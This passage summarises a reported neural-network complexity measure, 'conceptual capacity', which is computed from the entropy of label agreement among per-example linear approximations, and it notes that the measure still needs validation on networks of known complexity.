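Szymanski and colleagues report that their measure, conceptual capacity, meets this requirement and the other two that Neyshabur and colleagues set. They approximate the network by a linear function at each training example, check how often each pair of approximations gives the same labels, and compute the entropy of the resulting similarity matrix. A linear network scores zero because all its approximations are identical, and a ReLU network can score at most its number of units. The measure depends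 on the network's function and the data, so ReLU rescaling does not change it and it can be used to compare different architectures. Tests on networks of known complexity are still needed to show that its values mean the same thing in different networks.
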